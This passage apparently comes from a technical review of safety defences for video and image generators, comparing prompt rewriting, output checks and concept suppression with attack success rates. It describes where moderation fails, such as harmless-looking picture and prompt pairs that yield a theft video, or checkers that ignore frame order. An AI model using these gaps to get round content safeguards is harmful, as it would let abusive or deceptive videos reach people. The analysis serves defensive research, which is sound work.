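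*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) includes such a check in a related method for image generators. The method pairs harmful prompts with minimally edited safe versions to find how the two differ inside the model. It discards a pair if the edited prompt is still unsafe, introduces another category of harm, or changes the main harmless content. It applies these three tests only when preparing data, but a rewriter for video prompts could apply them to live requests.

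Zou and colleagues also ran TrajShield on Kling without the rewriting stage. The attack success rates rose sharply, and in four of the categories they report, they ended up higher than with no defence at all:

| Category | No defence | TrajShield without rewriting | Full TrajShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 56% | 68% | 22% |
| Disturbing content | 74% | 78% | 18% |
| Sequential action | 28% | 64% | 12% |
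| Coherent context | 42% | 72% | 14% |

The paper doesn't discuss this or specify what prompt the reduced system sends to the generator. One possible explanation is that it sends the full predicted story, which spells out harmful events the generator might otherwise have skipped. If so, an unfinished rewrite is more dangerous than the original request. A system whose rewriter times out or returns something unusable should therefore refuse the request and never pass on the expanded story.

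### The car park prompt before and after

With the invented scores and the 0.6 threshold used earlier, the trigger point is the middle state, so the rewriter has to keep the beginning and replace the rest. The new wording here is an illustration based on the rules.

| State | Predicted story | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | The men shout at each other between parked cars | Unchanged |
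| Middle | They stand chest to chest, one jabbing a finger | They argue across the roof of a car, each on his own side |
| End | One shoves the other against a car | One walks off to his own car and slams the door |

The prompt before rewriting:

> Two men in a heated argument in a parking lot.

The prompt after rewriting:

> Two men in a parking lot shout at each other between parked cars. They move to opposite sides of a car and keep arguing across its roof, each staying on his own side. One of them breaks off, walks to his own car and slams the door, while the other stares after him.

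The new prompt rightly omits the instruction to avoid physical contact. Image generators handle prohibitions poorly. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "naked running is forbidden", which may still produce a picture of a naked runner. Video generators may well have the same weakness, so it is safer to describe what replaces the fight. Here the car keeps the men apart, and the new ending fills the seconds that the generator would otherwise have filled itself.

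The user does lose the open ending of the original prompt. On another attempt, the men might have laughed and shaken hands. A vaguer rewrite would keep the ending more open but leave the generator more room to add the fight.

### When the harm is in the subject or the setting

Copying the context word for word is safe only if the context is harmless. Suppose a prompt asks for a man with an open stab wound who sits down in a café and orders coffee. The wound is part of the man's description, so TrajShield copies it into the new prompt, and the video will show it whatever the man does next. The risk scores may flag the first state, and the instruction may then call for removing the wound. That would conflict with the locked context, and the published method has no rule for which takes priority. Screening the subject and setting early on could catch the wound, but the published algorithm doesn't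 include this step.

The results of Zou and colleagues suggest that the working system is less strict than the description. Without a defence, 92% of Sora 2's videos in the public-figures category counted as harmful. With TrajShield, 22% did. That drop doesn't settle the matter, because the judge may have objected to what the public figures were doing, and a new action could fix that. Copyright is more telling. There the rate on Sora 2 fell from 74% to 14%, although a protected character should be just as recognisable doing something else. Probably the language model changes some subjects despite the rule, or the implementation includes a screen that the listing omits. (On Kling and Veo the copyright rate rose from 12% to 14%, but with 50 prompts per category that is a single video.)

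A builder can resolve the conflict by removing harmful content from the context before locking it. The image method with paired prompts can be used for this. It finds the risky phrase, swaps it for a harmless one if the risk is confined to one place, and otherwise rewrites cautiously around it. The man with the stab wound could become a man with a bandaged arm. After that, the context can stay fixed, and the rest of TrajShield works as described. Replacing names and brands for DALL-E 3 was the same type of edit.

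Sometimes the problem is the combination of setting and action. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pole dancing, which may be fine at a party and offensive at a funeral. TrajShield would keep the funeral and change the dancing, because it can change only the action. Someone who cared about the dancing would prefer to move it to a party.

### When the goal is harmful

TrajShield tries to stay close to the harmless part of what the user meant, which assumes that there is one. The car park prompt clearly has one, and the rewrite "Depict a tense interpersonal confrontation" leaves out the violence while keeping most of what the user wanted.

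When a user requests a clip that portrays an ethnic group as thieves, the system has to state the goal without harmful specifics. "Show people in a shop" is harmless but has little to do with the request. "Show that these people can't be trusted" is closer to what the user wanted, but it would direct the rewriter to preserve the prejudice. Neither is a good basis for a rewrite, because the purpose of the request was to express that prejudice.

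Deception is harder to spot because the harm lies in what viewers come to believe, which a description of the scene may not reveal. A fake news report that a polling station has closed early might contain nothing that looks unsafe. Its goal could be described as "show a news report about a polling station", and a faithful rewrite would still mislead voters.

The results by category fit this concern only loosely. With TrajShield, attacks still succeeded most often for discrimination, at 24.7% averaged over the six generators that Zou and colleagues tested. But violence was close behind at 23.0%, even though a harmless goal is often easy to find in that category.

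TrajShield never refuses a request. It sends the generator either the original prompt or a rewritten one, so a person who asks for propaganda always gets a video. It would be better to assess the goal before abstracting it, and refuse when removing the harm would also remove the point of the request. This will sometimes block legitimate requests, since a film-maker may have good reasons to want a bigoted character. It may therefore make sense to refuse more readily in some categories than in others.

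OpenAI's image generator blocks adversarial prompts far more often in some categories than in others. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 77.0% of adversarial prompts to GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe image. The system blocked 89.1% of prompts for sexual content, but for political content it blocked 9.2% and produced a safe image for 90.4%. The card doesn't mention a rewriting step or explain how so many adversarial prompts led to safe images.

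Another advantage of refusal is that the user can see it. If a service silently changes a prompt instead, the user may blame the generator for a strange result or not notice the change. Tech Policy Press's *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* recounts evidence from 2022 that DALL-E 2 added words such as "black" or "woman" to prompts to make its images more diverse. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a more open service, which rewrites every DALL-E 3 request by default but returns the new prompt with the image. A video service could also show users the new prompt, preferably before generating a clip they don't want.

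### VALOR, a selective rewriter for images

Zhao and colleagues built VALOR, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It's a useful comparison because it also leaves most harmless prompts alone, but it decides what to rewrite without predicting a story. Three checks look at the prompt:

- **Wording.** The prompt contains a word from a list of more than 150.
- **Meaning.** A sentence encoder turns the prompt and a set of unsafe phrases into vectors. The check flags a prompt whose cosine similarity with any of the phrases exceeds 0.32.
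- **Values.** The prompt resembles both a sensitive place and an inappropriate act, such as a parliament and pole dancing.

If any check is positive, VALOR rewrites the prompt. It first tests the intent by looking for a prohibition or negation attached to something unsafe, as in the naked-running example. The language model's instructions then depend on the type of problem. For ordinary unsafe content, it removes the harm and uses neutral language or metaphor. For a clash of values, it may suggest another setting, which TrajShield can't do. For a prohibition, it describes a warning sign instead of the forbidden activity.

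The word list is crude. It includes "baby", "knife" and "tutorial", so a prompt for a sleeping baby is handled under the instructions meant for unsafe content. This would be a serious fault in a system that refuses flagged prompts. With rewriting, the user may still get roughly the video they asked for, which is an argument for rewriting when the detector is poor.

If an image checker finds the result unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for an artistic illustration with a respectful composition, and generates again. In Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode, the system records the checker's verdict on this second image but returns the image even if it is unsafe. The paper's text also describes a safety check on the rewritten prompt before generation, which is missing from the pseudocode. A builder should add that check and make the system act on the second verdict.

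VALOR raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7% on sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' requests, and from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from the forum 4chan. RECE, which alters the generator to erase unwanted concepts, did slightly better on the sexual prompts (92.9%), but its images matched the text less well. VALOR's language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

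The paper's highest figures warrant more caution. In a comparison by category, VALOR's score on the same sexual prompts rises to 100%, while every other method's score stays the same as in the main comparison. VALOR probably ran with a different generator in the category comparison. It did reach 100% with PixArt-α, but that generator already produced 93.7% safe images without any defence. The results against four jailbreak methods, between 99.3% and 100%, may have the same problem.

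Zhao and colleagues also tested the system without the checks, so that the language model rewrote every prompt. On their set of prompts about values, 97.3% of images were safe, compared with 96.8% for the full system, so leaving unflagged prompts alone made almost no difference to safety. Rewriting everything has a false positive rate of 100% by definition, compared with 6.5% for the full system. These rates don't measure how much the unnecessary rewrites harmed the images, but an experiment with 1,891 people, which The Decoder reported, gives some idea. Automatic rewriting of prompts reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%.

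Another way to avoid unnecessary rewrites is to check the generated image before changing the prompt. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal model to compare the image with the user's prompt, then keep the image or revise the prompt. With up to three revisions, 31% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate, compared with 38% for a rewriter that saw only text. Using this method for video means generating a full clip before deciding whether to revise the prompt.

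VALOR has no representation of time. Neither "argument" nor "parking lot" is on its lists of blocked words, sensitive places and inappropriate acts, so only the similarity check could flag the parking lot prompt. Even then, the language model would have instructions to remove violence from a sentence that contains none. The instructions don't cover what happens next, so the new prompt could leave the ending as open as before.

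The second attempt in another style wouldn't help much either. Turning a photograph into an illustration may make nudity or gore less explicit, but a cartoon of a man stealing a handbag still shows a theft. Changing the style would also override the one the user chose, which TrajShield is designed to preserve. For video, the second attempt would have to change what happens in the clip, and the checker would have to judge the frames in order.

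## Combining rewriting with a check of the finished video

A rewriter can only predict what the generator will do. The generator may still add a shove to an argument that was rewritten to remove it, or produce a violent video from a prompt that the defence passed unchanged. The result also depends on chance. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, two clips made for the same harmful concept got different verdicts for 32% of the concepts tested, so a rewrite that gave a safe video once may give a harmful one the next time. An output check can catch these failures because it looks at the video itself.

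T2VShield, built by Liang and colleagues, uses both defences. A multimodal model rewrites every prompt, reasoning in steps and using retrieved examples of safe and harmful prompts. The model then checks its rewrite, and the system refuses the request if any risk remains. Otherwise, the generator makes the video and the system checks it.

### How T2VShield checks a video

The check examines the whole video, as well as overlapping clips of about 15 frames and about 5 frames. At 24 frames per second, these clips last roughly 0.6 and 0.2 seconds. Liang and colleagues chose such short clips because harmful content often appears in only a few frames, which a check that samples the video sparsely can miss.

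Each segment goes through two inspections. An image detector looks at sampled frames for NSFW ("not safe for work") content. A multimodal model also describes the segment in words, and text classifiers examine the description for forbidden content and for vague wording that might conceal it. If either inspection finds a violation in any segment, the system rejects the whole video. Write $\mathcal{W}$ for the set of segments, $I(w)$ for the image detector's verdict on segment $w$ and $D(w)$ for the verdict on its description, with 1 meaning a violation. The rule is then

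$$\text{reject}(\mathcal{V}) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \max\left(I(w),\, D(w)\right)$$

The image half of this rule is the same as the static risk formula, because a maximum over clips of a maximum over frames is just a maximum over all frames. Cutting the video into clips therefore helps the image detector only by making it check more frames. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* scored all 97 frames of each of 107 harmful clips that had passed an eight-frame check, and this caught 35 of them. The other 72 passed on every frame and were harmful only as sequences.

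The descriptions have to catch those, since the short clips don't help much there either. At 0.6 seconds, a clip is too short to show someone stealing a handbag. In the café theft, only the description of the whole video covers both the owner with the bag and the man leaving with it, and the description has to mention both. The check uses no clips between 0.6 seconds and the full video, although one state of the story lasts about two or three seconds in a short video.

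Even a checker that processes the whole video may ignore the order of its frames. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* tested X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a text, on 168 clips of real actions. Shuffling the frames changed the average score only from 0.2429 to 0.2430. But for a multimodal model that read eight frames in order, shuffling lowered the harm score for successful attacks from 0.76 to 0.46. People blocked 70.6% of the harmful clips in their original order and 16.0% of the shuffled versions. A builder can run this shuffling test on any candidate checker in an afternoon, though Liang and colleagues don't report it for theirs.

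### How much the check adds

Liang and colleagues measured how much the output check contributes by adding it to two versions of the rewriter. The basic version asks LLaVA, an open multimodal model, to rewrite the prompt. The full version adds the reasoning in steps and the retrieved examples. The paper labels these results as coming from Open-Sora, an open-source generator.

| System | Attack success rate |
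|---|---|
| Basic rewriter | 51.1% |
| Basic rewriter and output check | 42.2% |
| Full rewriter | 29.7% |
| Full rewriter and output check | 22.4% |

Adding the check to the full rewriter cut the rate of harmful videos by 7.3 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the harmful videos that the rewriter had let through. The test used 280 prompts, so the difference is about 20 videos. If the researchers generated new videos for each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Human raters saw a slightly larger drop, from 29.3% to 20.2%.

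It's also unclear which generator these figures describe. The main comparison gives T2VShield a rate of 17.2% on Open-Sora, and a test at four video resolutions gives between 16.8% and 17.7%. The 22.4% figure also appears in the timing results, but there it is labelled CogVideoX. The experiment in the table probably ran on CogVideoX too and was mislabelled. A separate retrieval experiment, also labelled Open-Sora, gives 26.3% for the full rewriter, where the table gives 29.7%. Depending on which figures are compared, the output check lowered the rate by as little as 3.9 points (26.3% to 22.4%) or as much as 12.5 (29.7% to 17.2%).

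The label changes how T2VShield's check compares with simpler ones. Liang and colleagues tested three single-method checks without rewriting. The first ran an image classifier on ten frames. The second described the video in words and classified the description. The third gave GPT-4o one frame per second and rejected videos with a risk score of 60% or more. The table shows each check's reduction in the attack success rate, in percentage points.

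| Single-method check | Open-Sora | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| Description of the video | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 8.4 |

Adding T2VShield's check to the basic rewriter cut 8.9 points. If that result is from Open-Sora, the check's extra clips and descriptions did no better than a small classifier given ten frames. If it is from CogVideoX, the check did far better than either of the simple classifiers and about as well as GPT-4o. The paper doesn't test the three scales or the two inspections separately, so it doesn't show which parts a builder could drop.

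The weak results for GPT-4o are odd, because GPT-4o was also the judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded. As a check on CogVideoX, it let through videos for 47.2% of the prompts that it then judged harmful. Two uses of the same model with the same information should rarely disagree so much. Perhaps the judge had the original prompt and the check didn't, which would fit the earlier suspicion that GPT-4o flags more when it is told what to look for. Liang and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

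### What the one-hit rule costs harmless videos

A rule that rejects a video after a single hit gives every segment a chance to raise a false alarm. Take a video of 120 frames, which is five seconds at 24 frames per second, and cut it without overlap. There are 8 clips of 15 frames, 24 clips of 5 frames and the video as a whole, so 33 segments. Suppose that each segment of a harmless video has a 1% chance of a false alarm and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one is

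$$1 - 0.99^{33} \approx 28\%$$

The 1% is invented for illustration. If neighbouring clips share half their frames, there are 63 segments and the figure rises to 47%. A 30-second video cut without overlap has 193 segments, which gives 86%. Real errors would be correlated, since the same frame appears in segments at all three scales and will tend to mislead the detector each time. For the 120-frame video without overlap, the true rate would therefore be between 1% and 28%.

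Liang and colleagues report no false alarm rate, for single segments or for whole videos. They suggest that describing a video in words causes fewer false alarms than classifying single frames, but give no measurement. They could have counted the rejections when they ran 300 harmless prompts through the system to measure video quality. The quality scores don't show how many videos were rejected, because rejected videos aren't scored.

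OpenAI reported a 3% false alarm rate for violence and gore in Sora 2. A rule that flags a video if any of its 33 independent segments is flagged could match that only if each segment's false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%.

Wrongly blocking even 3% of harmless videos is a lot when most videos are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 videos are violent, then at OpenAI's rates for violence the check would block 95 of those and 297 harmless ones, so about three in four blocked videos would be mistakes. Ordinary harmless videos are probably easier to recognise than the ones in OpenAI's test, which came from adversarial prompts. Still, a system that refuses whenever the check flags a video will often refuse people who did nothing wrong.

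Setting the threshold takes a decent number of harmless videos. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* used 30 clips to set a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, and found that resampling those clips could move the threshold anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless videos with no false alarms.

### Results of the full system

Liang and colleagues also tested T2VShield on three commercial generators. The middle column shows results for the GPT-4o check alone, which outperformed the other single-method output checks on all three.

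| Generator | No added defence | GPT-4o check | T2VShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 75.5% | 73.7% | 9.1% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 22.9% | 14.2% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 33 points across these services, and Kling accounts for most of it. On Pika and Luma, T2VShield roughly halved the attack success rate. The drop on Kling probably came more from the rewriter than from the output check, since none of the single-method output checks lowered the rate there by more than two points. But the paper doesn't include a test on Kling with either the rewriter or the output check switched off.

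A further test used 50 harmful descriptions from SafeWatch, a large collection of unsafe videos. T2VShield cut the attack success rate from 47.8% to 12.3% on CogVideoX and from 49.2% to 16.8% on Open-Sora. These were easier prompts. A keyword list alone brought the CogVideoX figure down to 25.4%, which suggests that many of them state the harm openly. The rewriter's retrieved examples also come from SafeWatch, and Liang and colleagues don't mention keeping the test descriptions out of that pool. (The same four percentages appear later in the paper as averages over the 14 categories of T2VSafetyBench. One of the two attributions is presumably a mistake.)

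None of this is much evidence about harm that exists only in a sequence, because the paper gives no numbers for the full system on thefts or threats that depend on the order of events.

### Running time and live video

T2VShield took 1,701 seconds to rewrite and check 100 samples on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, or about 17 seconds per video. The GPT-4o check took about 5 seconds and the image classifier about 3. Liang and colleagues don't report separate times for rewriting and checking, so a builder who wants only the output check can't tell how long it would take.

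Videos from ordinary traffic may well take longer to check than those in the test, which came from jailbreak prompts. The published algorithm can finish early on a harmful video because it stops as soon as one segment fails, but it has to check every segment of a harmless one. Running the image classifier first, then describing the whole video before any of the short clips, would at least reduce the computation needed to reject a video.

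Seventeen seconds is tolerable when the user is already waiting for a clip to render. It is far too slow for video that the user watches as the model makes it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes how Runway, a company that makes video generators, handles this. With its ordinary models, Runway scans the prompt, generates the video and scans the result before showing it. For live video it has designed a system with three checks:

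- It scans the prompt before the stream starts.
- During the stream, it sends frames to a fast moderation model, which takes less than half a second on average, and halts the stream if the model finds a problem.
- Before the user can download or share the clip, it checks the whole video, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context.

In Runway's tests, the prompt check blocked the worst content, but borderline prompts sometimes got through and produced glimpses of forbidden material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell gives no rates for missed videos or false alarms.

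Only the check of the finished video could recognise a theft, but by then the user has seen the whole clip. The check can still stop the video from spreading, which is most of the protection that matters when someone generates violent footage to share. It doesn't protect a user who asked for a busy café or a tense argument and watched something upsetting.

### Adding an output check to story-level rewriting

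TrajShield has no output check. Zou and colleagues suggest that moderating the finished video might make it more robust, but leave this to future work. No published experiment seems to have combined a rewriter that predicts how the story will unfold with an output check that examines frames in order. T2VShield comes closest, but its rewriter looks for risky elements in the prompt and doesn't predict what happens next.

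The combination has already been tested in a loose sense, because Sora 2 blocked some finished videos itself. The 20.9% of attacks that succeeded there against TrajShield presumably got past OpenAI's output check too. Without TrajShield, 90.7% of attacks succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, where its safeguards caught at least 95% of unsafe videos in every category. The benchmark's judge may count as unsafe many videos that OpenAI's policies allow. Outsiders can't measure how much OpenAI's check contributed because they can't turn it off.

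Multiplying the two failure rates is not a reliable way to estimate how many attacks would get past both defences. If TrajShield lets through 20% of attacks and a check misses 75% of harmful videos, multiplication gives 15%. That figure assumes the check misses the same share of the harmful videos that survive rewriting, but those may be the subtler ones. A proper experiment would run the same prompts with no defence, with each defence alone and with both, making several clips per prompt. It would also need harmless prompts to count false alarms, and a judge other than the model that does the checking.

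The predicted story could also improve the output check. TrajShield already describes the beginning, middle and end, so the checker could compare each of three consecutive stretches of the video with the matching description. These stretches would be longer than T2VShield's short clips but shorter than the whole video. In the café example, the checker could check whose bag the man is carrying when he leaves. The risk is that a checker given a description of a theft will report one in a harmless video that shows a handbag. It would be safer to give it the rewritten story and have it identify where the video departs from that story.

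### When to pass, rewrite, regenerate or refuse

T2VShield refuses when its output check finds a problem, while TrajShield never refuses. A combined system can do better than either by choosing its response based on what it finds. The order of steps below is a proposal that combines the parts described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stage | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The purpose of the request is harmful | Refuse |
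| Prompt | No state of the predicted story exceeds the risk threshold | Pass the prompt unchanged |
| Prompt | A state exceeds the threshold | Rewrite from that state and score the new story |
| Prompt | The new story still exceeds the threshold, or the rewriter fails | Refuse |
| Video | The check finds nothing | Show the video |
| Video | The check finds harm in the first video | Rewrite again, using what the check found, and regenerate |
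| Video | The check finds harm in the second video | Refuse |

Videos made from unchanged prompts need the output check as much as those made from rewritten ones. If the language model wrongly predicts that an argument will stay verbal, only the output check can catch a punch in the finished video. For the most serious material, such as sexual content involving children, the system should end the request the first time the check flags a video, without a second attempt.

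Regenerating mainly helps with false alarms and with innocent prompts that produced harmful videos, but each new video is another chance for the check to miss something. Suppose that 30% of the videos from a set of prompts are harmful, and that the check catches a quarter of those and raises no false alarms. If the system refuses whenever the check flags a video, 22.5% of requests end in a harmful video. If it first retries once with the same prompt, 24.2% do, but about 5% of requests end in a safe video instead of a refusal. That may be acceptable for users who typed something innocent, but the added risk is a reason to retry only once and to change the prompt first.

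The second rewrite can use what the check found in the first video. If the check finds that one man shoves the other three seconds in, the rewriter can start from the moment before, where the story is about to turn harmful. *VQQA* (2026) uses a similar loop to make videos better-looking and more accurate. It inspects the generated video, revises the whole prompt to address the faults it finds, and generates again. To use it for safety, a builder would have to replace its quality questions with safety ones.

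A retry also doubles the computation needed for that request. At the illustration's false alarm rate of 28%, regenerating flagged videos would add more than a quarter to the computation spent on harmless ones. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that uses less computation to spot a bad result, by decoding a rough preview partway through generation. A multimodal model receives the preview, the prompt and a predicted quality score, and returns a refined prompt. This method is also meant to improve quality, and it needs access to the generator's unfinished output, which customers of a commercial service don't have. A provider could try it for safety. Because the generator denoises the whole clip at once, even an early preview covers the ending, though it may be too blurred to tell a shove from an embrace.

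## Intervening during generation when the request includes an image

Many video generators accept a picture along with the prompt. The picture usually becomes the first frame, and the text describes what happens next. A defence that checks only the text therefore can't take into account what the picture shows.

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a woman reading a menu in a café, with her handbag on the next chair and a man standing beside it, and types "the man picks up the bag and walks out". The picture is harmless, and so is the sentence by itself, because the bag could be the man's own. But a video made from both would show a theft. TrajShield would predict a story from the sentence alone, probably find nothing risky in it and pass it on unchanged.

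A rewriter that could see the picture might have the man sit down at another table instead, but substituting a different action doesn't always work. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. The video would still be fake footage of real people whatever action the rewriter substituted.

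### Filters that see only half of the request

Ma, Liu and colleagues collected 392 start frames, from sources such as photo datasets and YouTube videos, and paired each with a prompt meant to produce a harmful video. They then checked the prompts with the filter LLaMA-Guard and the frames with the filter LLaVA-Guard. They report an 80% failure rate across seven of their ten categories of harm. LLaMA-Guard caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts.

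Some of the pairs are easier than the café request. In one, the picture shows hands next to a knife, and the prompt has the hands stab themselves. A text rewriter could handle that without seeing the picture. The paper describes seven of its nine illustrated examples as benign in both picture and prompt. The researchers didn't test a filter that reads the picture and the prompt together, so their result is evidence only against filters that see one of the two.

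They tested five generators, all now several years old. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score (17.1, against 44.5 for CogVideoX) but also the lowest quality score (46.9, against 66.8). Some of its apparent safety probably came from failing to follow the prompts.

### How ConceptGuard detects a risky request

In *ConceptGuard*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a detector that checks both the text and the image. It compares each request with 200 named concepts, such as shooting and kidnapping, in four categories: sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity.

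CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space, encodes the picture, the prompt and every concept. An attention layer adjusts the picture and prompt vectors based on each other. The detector then merges the two, using weights set by a small network. The result is a score $s(I, T, c)$ for how closely the picture $I$ and the text $T$ together match the concept $c$.

The detector learns from batches of $N$ unsafe pairs, each with its own concept $c_i$ and a safe version of the same pair. The training loss is

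$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(I_i, T_i, c_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(I_i, T_i, c_j)/\beta} + e^{s(I_i^{\text{safe}}, T_i^{\text{safe}}, c_i)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor that the detector also learns. The loss is low when an unsafe pair scores high for its own concept and low for the other concepts in the batch, and when the safe version scores low for that concept. A second loss does the same in the other direction, matching concepts to pairs, and training minimises the sum.

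The training data come from ConceptRisk, a set of 8,000 examples with 40 for each concept. For each example, the language model Grok-3 wrote an unsafe picture description and an unsafe video prompt, then rewrote both to make them safe. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the pictures. Each harmful request pairs a picture with text, at least one of which is unsafe.

None of them combines a safe picture with safe text, although Ma, Cai and colleagues say that harm can arise when both look benign. The loss uses a safe picture with safe text only as the example that should score low. Training therefore doesn't teach the detector to flag the café request, and may make it more likely to let the request through.

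Grok-3 was also told to make the safe versions positive and wholesome, so the detector never had to distinguish a heated argument from a fight. Some of the concepts could cause false alarms too. The list includes "fruit" and "beaver", presumably for their slang meanings, and the paper doesn't test whether an ordinary fruit stall triggers the detector.

On its own test data, ConceptGuard was the most accurate detector:

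| Detector | All requests | Unsafe picture with safe text |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| LatentGuard and CLIPScore | 91.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.1% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 84.9% | 63.7% |

The second row combines a text detector trained on the same prompts with a similarity score for the image. The last two rows are general multimodal models without this training, so they are at a disadvantage. A version of ConceptGuard with much simpler merging still reached 94.4% overall, so the training data probably matter more than the attention layer.

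The detector also reached 96.0% accuracy on a version of T2VSafetyBench with added pictures, against 88.2% for Qwen. This test is not fully independent, because Grok-3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the added material here as well. The benchmark includes the three temporal categories, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for them separately.

### How ConceptGuard suppresses the concept

Suppression starts if the highest score exceeds 9.77. (A builder should note that $s$ itself can't exceed 1, so this threshold presumably applies to $s/\beta$.) The system takes the 15 concepts with the highest scores and puts their vectors in the columns of a matrix $E$. It then computes

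$$\Pi = E(E^{\top}E)^{-1}E^{\top}$$

Multiplying a word's vector $t$ by $\Pi$ gives its component along the unsafe concepts, and $t - \Pi t$ is the remainder. If a word's remainder is less than 98% as long as the average remainder of the other words, the system treats the word as risky and replaces $t$ with $t - \Pi t$. This changes the vectors the generator receives but not the user's written prompt.

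The generator uses the altered vectors only for about the first 13 denoising steps, then returns to the originals to preserve detail. Meanwhile, an image editor, Flux.1 Kontext, changes the uploaded picture to remove the top concept.

Ma, Cai and colleagues tested this on 100 unsafe requests with a modified CogVideoX, using Qwen to judge the videos:

| Intervention | Harmful videos |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
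| SAFREE | 80% |
| Suppressing randomly chosen concepts | 60–68% |
| Editing the picture only | 62% |
| Full ConceptGuard | 10% |

SAFREE, an earlier method, also removes unsafe concepts from the prompt's vectors, but it uses a fixed list and ignores the picture. Editing only the picture fails because the prompt can still describe unsafe content. In one example, the edited first frame showed a clothed woman, but the prompt had her undress, so the nudity returned later in the clip. The paper doesn't test suppressing the detected concepts in the text while leaving the picture alone, which would have shown how much the image editor contributes.

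Random suppression, which removes concepts unrelated to the request and edits the picture to match, prevented about a third of the harmful videos. This is worrying because almost any disturbance may make a video less harmful by making it less like what the user asked for. Ma, Cai and colleagues do not measure video quality or the effect on harmless requests, so some of the drop to 10% may have come from spoiled videos.

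ConceptGuard's suppression step requires access to the generator's internals, so the full method won't work with every generator, even though the paper describes it as model-agnostic. The operator has to replace the prompt's vectors inside the generator and switch them back partway through denoising. A customer of a closed service could run the detector and edit the picture, but couldn't do the suppression.

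### The cost of changing the generator

An operator with full access could also retrain the generator, which Liang and colleagues tested alongside SAFREE. These tests used text prompts without pictures. To measure the damage to ordinary videos, they used Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A video-recognition network turns each clip into a vector of features. If the real clips' features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated clips' have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

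$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

In the table, ASR is the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts, and FVD is measured on videos generated from 300 harmless prompts. Lower is better for both. FVD describes the whole set of videos, so it doesn't show whether a given video matches its prompt.

| Defence | CogVideoX ASR | CogVideoX FVD | Open-Sora ASR | Open-Sora FVD |
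|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 474.6 | 52.9% | 639.1 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 1268.0 | 34.3% | 747.1 |
| Unlearning | 0.1% | 1469.5 | 45.2% | 919.4 |
| SAFREE | 55.3% | 474.6 | – | – |
| T2VShield | 22.4% | – | 17.2% | 634.5 |

Adversarial training is the warning-screen method mentioned earlier. Unlearning instead trains the generator to get harmful videos wrong, by minimising its error on harmless videos minus its error on harmful ones. The formula doesn't limit how large the error on harmful videos can grow. Harmful videos also have people, streets and movements in common with harmless ones, which may be why the damage spreads to harmless ones.

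The near-zero rates on CogVideoX are therefore less impressive than they look, because a generator that can't make recognisable videos can't make harmful ones either. On Open-Sora, retraining damaged quality less but also stopped far fewer attacks. T2VShield's rewriting and output check did better on both measures. But retraining doesn't have to damage quality this much. Liang and colleagues used only 300 harmless videos and up to 100 passes through the data, and a larger set might have preserved quality better.

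They also count the training time against these methods, which seems wrong for a busy service. Adversarial training took about 12 hours on one H100 chip and did not slow generation afterwards. At 17 seconds per video, T2VShield would use more computation in total after roughly 2,600 videos. The loss of quality is a much better reason to avoid retraining.

SAFREE barely reduced the attack success rate. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) reports that SAFREE's released code for CogVideoX supports only nudity, which may partly explain the result, since the jailbreak prompts covered 14 categories. In the paper's test on nudity, SAFREE succeeded on 52% of videos. T2VUnlearning, a retraining method, succeeded on 88%, but often by removing the person. Only 33.4% of the frames that originally contained someone still did.

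Chen and Feng built a gentler method, SIRUS, which doesn't change the generator's weights. At each denoising step, it estimates the direction that would bring the unwanted concept back and subtracts it. This requires running the denoising network three times per step instead of the usual two. SIRUS succeeded on 80% of the nudity videos, where success means that the concept appears in fewer than four of 16 sampled frames. It kept the person in 78.5% of frames, with only a small loss of quality. The threshold for success is too lenient for a safety test, and if a single bad frame makes a video unsafe, 30% of SIRUS's videos still failed.

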